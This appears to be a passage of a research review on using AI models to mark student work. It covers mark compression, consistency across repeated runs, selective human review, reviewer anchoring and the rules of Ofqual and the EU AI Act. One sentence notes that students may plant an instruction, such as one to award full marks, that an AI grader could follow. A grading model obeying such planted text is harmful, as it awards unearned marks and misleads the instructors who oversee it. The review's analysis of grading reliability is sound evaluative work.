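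The models had the most trouble with one of the simplest criteria, whether the student had made a serious attempt at the task. In seven of the eight tasks in the main experiment, replacing a human rater with any of the models lowered agreement on this criterion. The human raters had accepted about 94% of answers, and in those seven tasks the models accepted nearly all of them. When so few answers should be rejected, failing to reject them is enough to lower alpha sharply, so a low alpha here is a poor measure of how hard the judgement was.

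### Which kind of complexity matters

The evidence that agreement is lower on questions that require harder thinking is weak. In the Linux exam, agreement hardly changed between levels once the models had the rubric. In the Durham physics study, the number of marks available, another rough sign of difficulty, explained only about a fifth of the variation in error.

Human disagreement limits how closely a model can match any one marker, but it doesn't explain the largest failures. On part E of the proof, the assistants agreed with each other but not with the model. The same happened with the school reading question about Rose's character.

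Linked steps cause grading errors when the grader lacks the student's earlier work or guidance on how to treat it, but not necessarily otherwise. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than any other in this section, came close to the human graders' totals on the thermodynamics exam when it had each student's whole script and instructions to follow errors through.

The range of acceptable answers is the best-supported explanation for differences in agreement, especially where the prompt leaves part of that range unstated. The strongest evidence comes from comparisons that change only the rubric and keep the same student answers, because the thinking and the number of steps also stay constant. On the algorithm problems that Pathak and colleagues studied, agreement with human marks rose sharply when the rubric listed several methods. In the Linux exam, adding the rubric raised the average ICC by 0.10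 at level 2, where agreement had been weakest, and by only 0.02 at level 4.

Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of the range of answers, because both rubrics also specified how to divide the marks. Part of the improvement may have come from better marking of partly correct work.

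## Compressed marks and other systematic errors

If a model marks every script five marks too low, a department can correct this by adding five to each. If it marks some scripts five too high and others five too low, with no pattern, the errors are the same size on average, but no adjustment will help. The table shows the difference for three invented essays that deserve 50, 62 and 74.

| Error | Marks from the model | Repair |
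|---|---|---|
| Uniform harshness | 45, 57, 69 | Add 5 |
| Compression | 56, 62, 68 | Double each mark's distance from 62 |
| Random error | 58, 55, 73 | None |

Uniform harshness or leniency moves every mark by the same amount, while compression pulls marks towards the middle. *Random error* varies from script to script without a pattern, and here it puts the weakest essay above the middle one. Adding a constant or stretching the scale can't correct that ordering, because both leave marks in the same order. Stretching also enlarges random error, so doubling the distances between marks turns an error of 3 points into one of 6. Random error can persist when the model marks the same script again, since a model can repeat an unpredictable mistake.

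Real marks usually contain a mixture of these errors. GPT-6 Astra's marks on the thermodynamics exam were close to purely lenient, about 1.8 points too high for students at every level. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) reports mainly harshness. Claude gave most students lower homework marks than the human grader did, but the students' averages from the two correlated at about 0.91 (R² = 0.83). A comparison of individual questions suggested that the human grader missed real errors more often than Claude flagged false ones, and so that some of Claude's apparent harshness was accurate marking.

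Some models mark much more harshly than others. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, although all twelve models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 56 points below, so a department that had corrected for its harshness would have needed a new correction after upgrading to 4.6.

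Sunkavalli also tested the repairs on essays not used to estimate them, measuring root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared gap), which gives large errors more weight than MAE does. Adding a constant estimated from 100 human-marked essays reduced the error from 191 points to 160, and a constant estimated from only ten reduced it to 167. Allowing a stretch as well brought it to 154, but this further reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the remaining error was specific to individual essays.

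### Fifty bioscience essays

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, looked for these errors in first-year bioscience. The researchers, from Cardiff, Sheffield Hallam and Melbourne, chose 50 essays of about 1,500 words from a UK university module. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, including content, organisation and presentation, and a weighted average of these gave the overall mark. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, both since replaced, then marked the essays with four prompting methods:

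- the essay and the rubric alone
- the same material, with the essays following one another in a single chat
- the addition of human marks as context
- the addition of human marks and feedback

The largest differences from human marks were on single criteria. When GPT-4o marked the essays in a single chat, its average mark for content was 16.1 points out of 100 too high. The largest gap on one essay was 40 points, for organisation. Overall marks were closer. The models' averages ranged from 3.6 points below the human average to 7.3 above it, and the gaps on individual essays ranged from −24 to +21, which is still enough to move a student by two degree classes.

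Both models compressed the marks with every method. The standard deviation of their marks was between 28% and 76% of that of the human marks. Marking in a single chat produced the narrowest range and the highest averages. Giving the models human marks and feedback improved a few results but did not remove the compression.

Kay and colleagues conclude that the models may broadly recognise better and weaker essays but give them marks that are too similar. However, their regression suggests that the models' marks are only weakly related to human marks. It predicts that a model will give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80, a rise of only 0.038 points for each human point. In a simple regression, this slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of model marks to the spread of human marks. With a ratio between 0.28 and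 0.76, the correlation would be only 0.05 to 0.14. Stretching marks like these would mostly enlarge random error. But the regression combines all the criteria and prompting methods, so it may understate the agreement on overall marks.

The single-chat result has a parallel in physics. In the first round of *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, each model marked three solutions to a problem in one prompt. With a mark scheme, the reported slopes of model marks against human marks ranged from 0.11 to 0.69. In the second round, newer models marked one solution at a time, and the slopes rose to 0.69–0.96. The researchers changed the models and the method together, so the improvement could come from either. ChatGPT-4o wrote all the solutions, so the results might differ for students' work.

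### Psychology assignments at three universities

The fullest test of compression is from outside the natural sciences. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham for *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them in March 2026, and all three models now have successors.

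Every model compressed the marks at every university. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The average of the three models' marks was 11.6 points above the human mark for assignments that humans marked below 50, and 11.9 points below it for first-class assignments (70 or more). For assignments that humans marked from 60 to 64, it was only 1.7 points below.

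The best QWK from any model or combination of models was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. The average error was 8.3 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge, and Corsi and colleagues calculate that different proportions of work in each degree class account for only 12% of that gap. Even among assignments with human marks in the 60s, the error was more than twice as large at Manchester Metropolitan as at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or the marking conventions could be responsible. Less reliable human marks can't be ruled out either, because each assignment had only one agreed mark.

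The models' error at Manchester Metropolitan also depended on the type of work. Their average was 6.0 points too low for research and laboratory reports but only 1.4 points too low for coursework essays. A correction estimated from essays would therefore still leave the marks for reports too low.

### Twenty-seven prompts

Corsi and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by changing the prompt. Their 27 versions combined three levels of rubric (none, a short summary or the full text), three levels of information about the mark range, and three ways of reaching a mark. The information about the range could include the share of assignments in each degree class, with or without a warning that language models tend to compress marks. The prompt asked the model to decide on a mark directly, assess each criterion first, or choose a degree class before the exact mark.

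The warning did not improve accuracy for any model and made Claude's marks slightly less accurate. The full rubric didn't help either, and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. On the Linux exam, by contrast, a detailed rubric had improved all four models' marking. That rubric listed accepted commands and deductions, whereas university essay criteria use phrases such as "excellent range and command of material", which leave the model to decide what counts as excellent. Kay and colleagues suspect that rubrics with levels such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" contribute to compression. They suggest more distinct descriptions but did not test any.

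Each model did best with a different prompt. Gemini was the most sensitive to the choice of prompt, with a root-mean-square error that ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. A prompt that worked well at one university often did badly at another. When the 27 prompts were ranked separately for each university, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.61 to 0.53. Some of this inconsistency is probably due to chance, because the comparison at Cambridge used only 27 assignments.

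### Why averaging the models helped so little

Averaging markers reduces random error less when they make similar mistakes. For three markers with equally large errors that correlate at c, the standard deviation of the averaged error is

single marker's error × √[(1 + 2c) / 3].

If the errors are independent, c is zero and the average has an error 42% smaller than a single model's. In the psychology study, the models' errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. The formula then predicts a reduction of about 3%, which matches the observed drop in root-mean-square error from 9.5 or 9.6 points for each model to 9.3 for their average. At each university, the QWK of a weighted average was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best single model. Averaging still meant that a department did not have to guess which model would do best.

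All three models were wrong in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. Corsi and colleagues take this as evidence of shared mistakes. But an error here means a difference from one human mark, so if a marker gave an essay ten points too many, three perfect graders would all appear to under-mark it. The correlations between the models' errors were still 0.74 to 0.78 after allowing for the human mark, but this could be because the models agreed about real differences in quality that the human mark had missed.

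The writing features offer more specific evidence of a shared bias. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features, including vocabulary, sentence length, grammar errors and word count. Human marks correlated reliably with five of them, and the models' averaged mark with twenty. The correlations went in the same direction, so the models mostly rewarded the same features more strongly. Averaging three marks reduces random error, which would also make correlations easier to detect. But averaging cannot easily explain the link with complex sentences, which appeared in each model's marks but not in the human ones. The pattern varied between universities. At Nottingham, the models' marks correlated more strongly than human marks with only 14 of the 33 features, about what chance would produce.

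If all the models give higher marks for complex sentences, averaging their marks will not remove that bias. The same applies to any bias they share that is linked to a student's stated identity.

### Compression as a way to reduce error

A grader that is unsure about a script can make its expected error smaller by giving a mark nearer the average. Suppose human marks have a standard deviation of 10, and a model's first estimates have the same average and spread but correlate with the human marks at only 0.6. The model then multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by a factor b. Its mean squared gap from the human marks is

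100 − 2b(60) + 100b²,

where 60 is the covariance, 0.6 × 10 × 10. This is 80 if the model leaves its estimates alone (b = 1). It reaches its minimum of 64 when b = 0.6, so the final marks have a standard deviation of 6. When the model's first estimate is 20 points above average, its best mark is 12 above. In general, a grader that minimises squared error should have a spread equal to the human spread multiplied by its correlation with the human marks.

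Language models do not necessarily mark this way. Their makers mostly train them to predict text and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, not to minimise the squared error of essay marks. But Corsi and colleagues made two choices that favour marks near the middle. They picked each model's prompt for its low root-mean-square error, and all three chosen prompts included the frequency of each degree class.

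Comparing each grader's spread with its correlation tests the argument. The physics figures below follow from the published slopes and correlations, and the psychology figures are for the average of the three models.

| Work and grader | Spread of marks as a share of the human spread | Share that would minimise squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Cambridge | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Psychology, Nottingham | 0.70 | 0.48 |
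| Psychology, Manchester Metropolitan | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Physics, GPT-5.1 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Physics, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Physics, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.10 | 0.87 |

At Cambridge, the models compressed the marks more than uncertainty about the human marks would justify. At the other two universities, they compressed the marks less than this uncertainty would justify, so a narrower spread would have reduced the squared error. The psychology comparison is approximate because the spreads come from a small set of calibration assignments, while the correlations are Spearman's and come from the remaining assignments.

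The physics results show that models do not always compress marks. Three of the four models used nearly the full human range or slightly more when they had a mark scheme. GPT-5.1 was the exception, mainly because it marked poor work too high. Its fitted line gives about 31% to a solution that humans gave zero and almost 100% to a perfect one.

### Compression that comes from the human marks

Part of the apparent compression comes from errors in the human marks, as in Bramley's plots against the senior examiner's mark. Scripts with very high marks are more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so a second person would usually mark them lower. Very low marks likewise tend to rise when a second person marks the script. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

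If two human markers' marks have the same spread and correlate at 0.6, a script that the first marker puts 20 points above average will get about 12 above from the second. Whichever marker's marks we sort the scripts by, the other marker appears to compress the scale. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, warn that plotting the differences between two measurements against one of them can show such a trend when there is none.

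Regression to the mean and the model's tendency to avoid extreme marks can both affect the same script. Suppose the human and machine marks correlate at 0.6.

| Second marker, for a script the first human puts 20 above average | Average mark, relative to the overall average |
|---|---|
| Another human | +12 |
| A perfect marker | +12 |
| A model with the same spread as the humans | +12 |
| A model that minimises squared error | +7.2 |

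The last figure is 7.2, not 12, because the model's estimate for such a script averages only 12 above the mean, and the model then multiplies that difference by 0.6.

The bioscience study is especially open to this problem. Kay and colleagues selected essays to cover a wide range of marks, but each essay had only one human mark, and those at the extremes probably included some marked unusually harshly or generously. A second academic marking the same 50 essays would probably have produced a narrower spread too. Kay and colleagues recognise that one human mark may be unreliable and recommend comparing models with a consensus.

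For the psychology assignments, how much the models compressed the marks depends on how reliable the human marks were. When a human mark was 20 points above average, the models' average was only about 5.4 above, a shortfall of 14.6. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.6, a perfect marker would fall short by 8 points, so unreliable human marks could explain a little over half of the apparent compression. Dracup's reliability figures for a psychology degree range from 0.47 to 0.93, which would put the share between nearly three-quarters and about a tenth.

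It cannot be the whole explanation. If two human markers use the same spread of marks, the difference between the second mark and the first correlates with the first at −√[(1 − r)/2], where r is the correlation between the two markers. Even if the two humans' marks were uncorrelated, this would be only −0.71. For the models, the correlation was between −0.79 and −0.83, so their marks really did have a narrower spread.

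### How to separate the causes

Researchers can run a fairer test when each script has two independent human marks. They sort the scripts by the first mark and compare the model with the second, whose errors did not affect the sorting. Sunkavalli did this for eleven models on 1,400 American school essays in four sets. In two sets, every model gave relatively high marks to weak essays and relatively low marks to strong ones. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. The models had appeared to compress the scale strongly on the Brazilian essays, but those had only one human mark each, so Sunkavalli treats the size of that effect as an upper bound.

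This test corrects for errors in the first human mark but not for random error in the model's marks. A model that used the full range but ranked the essays less accurately than the second human would still appear to compress them. Researchers therefore also need to compare the spread of the model's marks with the spread of real quality, which they can estimate from the covariance of two independent human marks. If human marks have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.6, their covariance is 60, so real quality has a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7. A model with a spread of 7.7 has the range of a perfect marker, even if it makes other mistakes. A model with a spread of 5 has compressed the marks, and comparing its spread with its correlation would show whether it has compressed them more than minimising squared error requires.

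Controlled tasks can also help rule out other explanations for compressed marks. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) does this by varying the task in its study of how models avoid extreme scores on a clinical rating scale. Researchers could do the same for student work by planting a known number of errors in correct solutions. If a model then deducted fewer marks per error than the mark scheme required, human disagreement could not be the reason.

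### Students near a boundary

Compression disadvantages students just above a grade boundary when that boundary is above the middle of the scale, as it is for a first-class mark. On the fitted line for the averaged psychology marks, an assignment with a human mark of 72 gets about 63, and the human mark would have to reach about 97 for the line to reach the first-class boundary of 70. Individual marks vary around the line, so some assignments would still get a first, but most students who earned one from a human would not.

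At the pass mark of 40, the error goes the other way. An assignment that a human failed with 35 would get about 53 on the same line. The student passes but may miss the chance to get help, and students who rely on the model to judge a draft may learn too late that the draft is weak.

Some students with a human mark of 72 got a first only because their marker was generous, so a lower mark from a model is not always unfair. But generous and harsh marks from different people tend to even out over a degree, whereas compression would lower the marks of a consistently first-class student in every module.

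Uniform harshness can do more damage than compression at a pass mark, although it is easier to correct. Sunkavalli set a hypothetical pass mark of 600 for the Brazilian essays. Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, failed 56% of the whole set when the human marks would have passed them. Adding a constant to the model's marks, based on 100 human-marked essays, cut this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that the human marks would have failed. Stretching the scale as well left both figures unchanged.

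## Repeated grading, confidence and human review

Adding a constant to every mark does not correct errors specific to individual scripts. Someone has to find those scripts, and if a human re-marked the whole class to do so, using the model would save no work. One way to narrow the search is to have the model mark each answer several times and send a human only the answers whose marks differ.

### Repeatability and correctness

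A model grader is *repeatable* if it gives the same work the same mark each time, even if that mark is wrong. For example, if it gives 0 out of 3 ten times in a row to the student who wrote v² = gh for the falling stone, it is perfectly repeatable but has failed every time to give credit for the energy equation.

Marks vary between runs because a language model chooses its words partly at random. At each step it gives every possible next word fragment a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely fragment, which should produce the same mark every time. In practice, tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which fragment it picks when two are almost equally likely, and the outputs of the two runs then diverge.

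Setting the temperature to zero apparently did not make marks fully repeatable in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, though the evidence is indirect. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, mark each answer 20 times at temperature zero and again at temperature one. Using a regression, they estimate that at temperature zero a single mark is about 80% accurate and the most common of the 20 marks is about 83% accurate. These figures would be equal if all 20 marks for each answer had been identical. The regression also draws on runs with altered prompts, so a direct count of identical marks would be better evidence. The reasoning models in the study had no temperature setting to adjust.

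Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, measured how consistently models grade science answers. Seven open models, which newer ones have overtaken, each judged five times whether an answer met one rubric item. The answers came from one dataset of long chemistry explanations and two of short science answers. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, but the majority decision was right only about three-quarters of the time. Even if the majority was wrong in every split vote, about 15% of all decisions must have been unanimous and wrong, which is roughly one in six unanimous decisions.

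Small differences between grading runs add up when a result depends on many decisions, as disagreements with a human marker do on a long rubric. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on research problems, raises this concern about its own automated judges because a submission passes only if it meets every relevant criterion.

### How selective review works

In *selective review*, the model marks each answer several times, and the most common mark becomes the provisional mark. The share of runs that gave this mark measures certainty. A human re-marks every answer whose certainty is below a chosen threshold, and the other provisional marks become final.

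Suppose a model marks 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. The threshold flags 200 answers, which include 60 of the wrong ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mark | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right mark | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 800 unreviewed marks contain 40 errors, or 5%, compared with 10% before the review. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 20 wrong marks and left the error rate among the rest at 10%, so the improvement comes entirely from how the marks were selected for review. The human reviewer also spent time on 140 marks that were already right. If the reviewer gets 5% of the flagged answers wrong, that adds 10 errors, for a total of 50 wrong marks instead of 40.

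A higher threshold catches more errors but takes more of the human's time. Korthals and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1, which here is

2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 140 + 40) = 0.40.

This formula gives an unnecessary review the same weight as a missed error. A department might reasonably disagree, since a missed error loses a student marks while an unnecessary review takes a marker a minute or two. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier scheme that instead set the threshold to keep errors among the automatic marks below a limit.

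### The SURE study

Korthals and colleagues call their version SURE, for Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation. They tested it on work by 46 graduate students in a programming course for psychologists at the University of Amsterdam. The five assignments had 130 open questions and coding exercises, each marked from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Three or four of the researchers marked each answer, and their most common mark served as the reference.

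Three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b) scored each answer 20 times. The researchers also pooled the three models' marks. They tuned agreement thresholds on the first assignment and applied the median, 0.7, to the other four. At that threshold, an answer went to a human if fewer than 14 of its 20 marks agreed.

On the four test assignments, the pooled models with human review reached an estimated accuracy of 93%, within the human markers' range of 91% to 95%. The single models with review reached 78% to 89%. The threshold of 14 matching marks was too low for the single models, which often gave the same wrong mark at least that many times.

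The single models were weaker but looked more efficient because they flagged so little. They often saved considerably more marking time than the pooled models, in some cases over 80%, while the pooled models typically saved 26% to 58%. The abstract gives a figure of 40% to 90%, which leaves out the lower part of the pooled models' range.

Human review most helped the students whose work the models had marked least accurately. Without review, the pooled models put one student's assignment grade 3.2 points outside the range that the human marks would have produced on the Dutch ten-point scale. Review reduced the largest such gap to 0.4 points.

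Korthals and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral, a model for writing code. Each model scored every answer seven times. The table compares course grades with the range of grades from the human marks.

| Grader | Course grades inside the human range | Largest gap outside it | Human marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 74% | 0.5 | All |
| GPT-5, majority of seven | 78% | 0.6 | All |
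| GPT-5 with review | 87% | 0.5 | 93% |
| Three models pooled, no review | 24% | 0.9 | All |
| Three models pooled, with review | 96% | 0.3 | About 40% |

One human marker's 12.5 hours of marking would have fallen to 52 minutes with GPT-5 or 7.2 hours with the pooled models. These times exclude the work of running the models.

The researchers suggest that models like GPT-5 might remove the need for human oversight. The small gaps support this for course grades, where errors on individual answers partly cancel. However, GPT-5's few flags don't show that its unflagged marks are right, because its repeated marks were very consistent whether or not they matched the reference. The pooled models' 96% also has a weakness as evidence, because humans supplied a large share of those marks and the same humans' marks defined the range.

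The researchers simulated review by someone who had never seen the model's mark. They replaced each flagged mark with one that a randomly chosen human marker had already given, independently of the models, rather than having anyone re-mark the answer.

### Errors that every run shares

Repeated marking works when the model is most likely to give the right mark but sometimes gives a wrong one. The table shows what happens with a yes-or-no decision and five independent runs.

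| Chance that one run is right | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that all five runs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | Almost none |
| 60% | 68% | 1% |
| 20% | 6% | 33% |
| 2% | Almost none | 90% |

In the bottom row, the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, so voting cannot correct it and more runs would not help. Nine times out of ten, the runs all agree, so nobody is alerted to the mistake.

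Dias, Breazeal and Rogers (2026), in *A Multimodal, Uncertainty-Aware, and Transparent AI Grading Tool for Scalable Automated Grading*, had GPT-5.4 nano score each question in 95 data science assignments at MIT three times. On 30 recorded mock interviews, it marked essentially every one below the average of two human markers, typically by about 15% of the marks available. Every run shared this harshness, so comparing runs could not reveal it. On these interviews and on written answers, the runs disagreed slightly less where the model's marks were far from the humans', although the difference could be due to chance. Disagreement between runs predicted the size of the error only for programming, and only weakly, with a correlation of 0.30.

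Dias and colleagues conclude that the type of assignment is a better guide to which marks need human review than the model's consistency, and they recommend accepting programming marks automatically. Their own data make that recommendation hard to defend. The average difference between machine and human marks on programming was close to zero, but on 19 of the 35 assignments they differed by at least 10% of the marks available. Some of those gaps may be human error, since the two markers agreed least on programming, but individual students could still receive the wrong mark when the average difference is near zero.

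SURE's results were probably better partly because it pooled different models, which can expose a mistake that one model repeats. Pooling helps less when the models make similar errors, and on the psychology assignments the errors of three leading models correlated at 0.90 or more. Students may also write text aimed at the grader, such as an instruction to award full marks, and every run may follow it.

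### Stated confidence

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to ask the model how sure it is. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues had their models state a confidence from 1 to 10 with each decision. They compared this rating with the share of five runs that agreed and with the probability the model gave to the word "yes" or "no" in its verdict.

Stated confidence was the best *calibrated*, meaning it came closest to the actual rate of correct decisions. The average gap was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for agreement between runs and 0.24 for the word probabilities. But calibration matters less for selective review than whether confidence is higher for correct decisions than for wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a marker decide which answers to check.

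The more useful test measures how often a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 50%. The best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 67%, and the other large models averaged about 62%. Part of the difficulty is that the models were nearly always confident, with 86% of the stated confidences and word probabilities combined above 0.8.

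If a department allowed errors in no more than 5% of the automatic decisions, even the best runs on these datasets could automate only 11% to 20% of the work, and a human would have to check the rest. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues still recommend using stated confidence to select marks for automation, and it did beat the alternatives. Current models could give different results, because both their accuracy and how well their stated confidence reflects it may have changed.

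### Using the rest of the exam

Kortemeyer and Nöhl looked for doubtful marks in the pattern of the whole class's results. On the ETH thermodynamics exam, they used *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gives the chance that a student will earn a particular rubric item as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. The filter compares p with the machine's mark and sends the item to a human if the gap is too large. The table gives an example with a = 1.5, b = 0 and a largest permitted gap of 0.3.

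| Student | Expected mark | Machine's mark | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (θ = 1) | 0.82 | 1 | 0.18 | Accept |
| Strong (θ = 1) | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | Human review |
| Weak (θ = −1) | 0.18 | 1 | 0.82 | Human review |
| Weak (θ = −1) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | Accept |

Unlike simple voting, this can catch an error that all ten of their repeated runs shared. But it flags surprising marks, which are not always wrong. If a weak student solves the item and the machine wrongly gives zero, the last row applies and the error goes undetected. The filter would thus tend to catch undeservedly low marks for strong students but miss them for weak students. Kortemeyer and Nöhl included an option that removes this problem by sending every item marked wrong to a human, but it does not catch undeserved credit for a strong student.

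Without the filter, R² between GPT-4 Turbo's marks and human marks was only 0.43 to 0.48 on the whole exam. With it, R² rose to about 0.91 when the machine handled half the grading and 0.96 when it handled a fifth. Part of this rise is automatic if the totals include the items that humans marked, because those match the reference by definition. GPT-6 Astra later reached 0.94 on the same exam with no filter, so using a better model achieved about as much as giving humans more than half the grading.

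The method was less productive on a calculus exam at the same university. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) had GPT-5 mark the handwritten parts of 342 scripts on 19 rubric items. Before filtering, its totals had an R² of 0.85 with the teaching assistants' totals. Under strict settings, the accepted marks were as accurate as human ones, but about 70% of the items still went to humans.

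One reason is that many items did little to distinguish students by ability. Almost everyone earned three of the items on differential equations, and almost nobody earned the last one. The expected mark on such items is nearly the same for every student, so the filter has no information about the individual. Multiple-choice questions carried most of the exam's marks, and the researchers suspect that students put less effort into the written problems.

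In one script, a strong student made a sign error in the first step, and the filter rejected four of the machine's decisions in a row. The teaching assistant had given credit for the later steps because they followed correctly from the wrong value. The script did need human review, although the filter did not account for follow-through and rejected the decisions only because the run of marks was unexpected.

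### Checking every mark

The alternative is to have a human confirm every mark. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, did this in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Students sat six ten-minute tests, each with two handwritten exercises. Software scanned the sheets and cut out each answer without the student's name. GPT-5.1 then gave each image five marks out of 10, using a worked solution and a detailed rubric. A human grader saw the answer, all five marks, the model's reasons and a provisional mark, which the grader accepted or changed.

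The researchers used the highest of the five marks as the provisional mark, to protect students from harsh errors. This makes the provisional marks somewhat lenient. If five marks vary around their average with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest is about 0.6 points above that average. The researchers also tried to flag answers on which the five marks differed, but found no threshold that reliably separated harmless variation from real errors, so they kept the human check for every answer.

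In a timed comparison, six experienced graders marked sets of 30 answers with and without the model's help. Assistance cut marking time by 23% on average, with a 95% interval from 1% to 41%, though the paper's introduction gives 16%. In two of the twelve comparisons, assistance made the grader slower. These times exclude the work of revising the rubrics, which the researchers had to do repeatedly before the model applied them as intended. An early rubric gave 4 of 10 points for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. A course that reuses its questions could also reuse the revised rubrics for several years.

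In about 3% of the comparisons between a human and GPT-5.1, the gap was larger than those between two humans. The compulsory check is meant to catch these errors, but because there is no reliable warning sign, a human has to look at the other 97% as well.

Sapkota and Murshed (July 2026) compared six configurations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with human marks on 28 scripts from a seven-question discrete mathematics exam. The best configurations matched the human mark exactly on an average of 22% of answers. An instructor who insisted on the original human marks would have had to change nearly four in five of the marks from those configurations, though many of the changes would be small.

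The lenient prompt reduced the average error for every configuration, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it also lowered the correlation between total marks from 0.58 to 0.34. Sapkota and Murshed recommend that an instructor approve every grade and propose a second check in which a model compares random groups of answers and flags similar work that received different marks. They did not test either step with instructors, so the study has no figures for time saved or corrections made.

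### Whether reviewers drift towards the machine

Human review protects students only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the model. A reviewer who has just accepted 40 sensible marks may read the next answer less carefully, or accept a doubtful 7 as close enough.

The Brussels results show signs of this. When graders could see the model's mark, the typical gap between their mark and the model's shrank, but the average gap stayed about the same because a few large disagreements remained. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues interpret this as *anchoring*, in which a number people have already seen pulls their judgement towards it. The pattern suggests that the graders still corrected gross errors but accepted small differences.

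Anchoring also weakens one of the study's main comparisons. On one question, two graders working without the model agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70, while graders who could see the model's marks agreed with it at 0.85 to 0.87. The higher figure does not show that the model marks like a human, because seeing its marks could have influenced the graders. The marks that graders gave without help are better evidence. For these, the median gap was one point, both between two humans and between a human and the model.

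Graders may sometimes be right to move towards the model's grade, since its reasons may remind a tired grader of a line in the rubric. Graders said they felt more consistent with the model's help, but they did not always follow it. On another question, both graders applied a step that the rubric did not mention, and one of them agreed with the model much less than usual.

To tell whether a machine's marks help human graders or mislead them, researchers would need to plant errors in those marks. They could show one group of graders the correct mark for an answer, another group a mark that is two points too high, and a third group no mark at all. If the second group's marks were higher than the third's, the planted error would have caused the difference. A department could also mix a few answers with planted errors into ordinary marking to check whether its reviewers were still paying attention.

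### Rules in England and the European Union

Yeadon and colleagues note that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, has said that using AI alone to award marks does not comply with its current regulations. Ofqual regulates school and vocational qualifications, including GCSEs and A-levels, but not university degrees.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, at any level of education, as high-risk, so they carry duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The people who oversee such a system must be able to override it and must be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as education, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a university's deadline depends on that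 amendment.

Korthals and colleagues argue that selective review fits the Act because instructors keep control of the doubtful cases. It is less clear whether it would satisfy Ofqual, because in the example of 1,000 answers the machine is the only marker for 800 of them. The Brussels procedure, in which a person confirms every mark, avoids that objection but saved only about a quarter of the marking time.

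## Whether the written feedback is correct and useful

A teacher who confirms a model's mark may not check the comment beneath it, although the comment is the part students can learn from. The same mark can come with very different comments. The averaging function in the section on programming starts its total at 1 instead of 0, so every average it returns is too high. A smaller fault is that the last line divides by zero if a list contains no positive numbers. A model could give the function 8 out of 10 and add any of these comments.

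| Comment | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Your averages are all too high. What should `total` be before the loop adds anything? Also try a list with no positive numbers." | Correct and complete |
| "If the list has no positive numbers, the last line divides by zero." | Correct, but misses the main error |
| "Your loop stops before it reaches the last number." | Names an error that isn't there |
| "Change the second line to `total = 0`, and return 0 if `count` is 0." | Correct, but gives away the solution |

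A study that compared only marks would rate all four equally. The last comment would do no harm after the deadline, but a student who still has to fix the program could copy the change without understanding it.

### How researchers measure feedback

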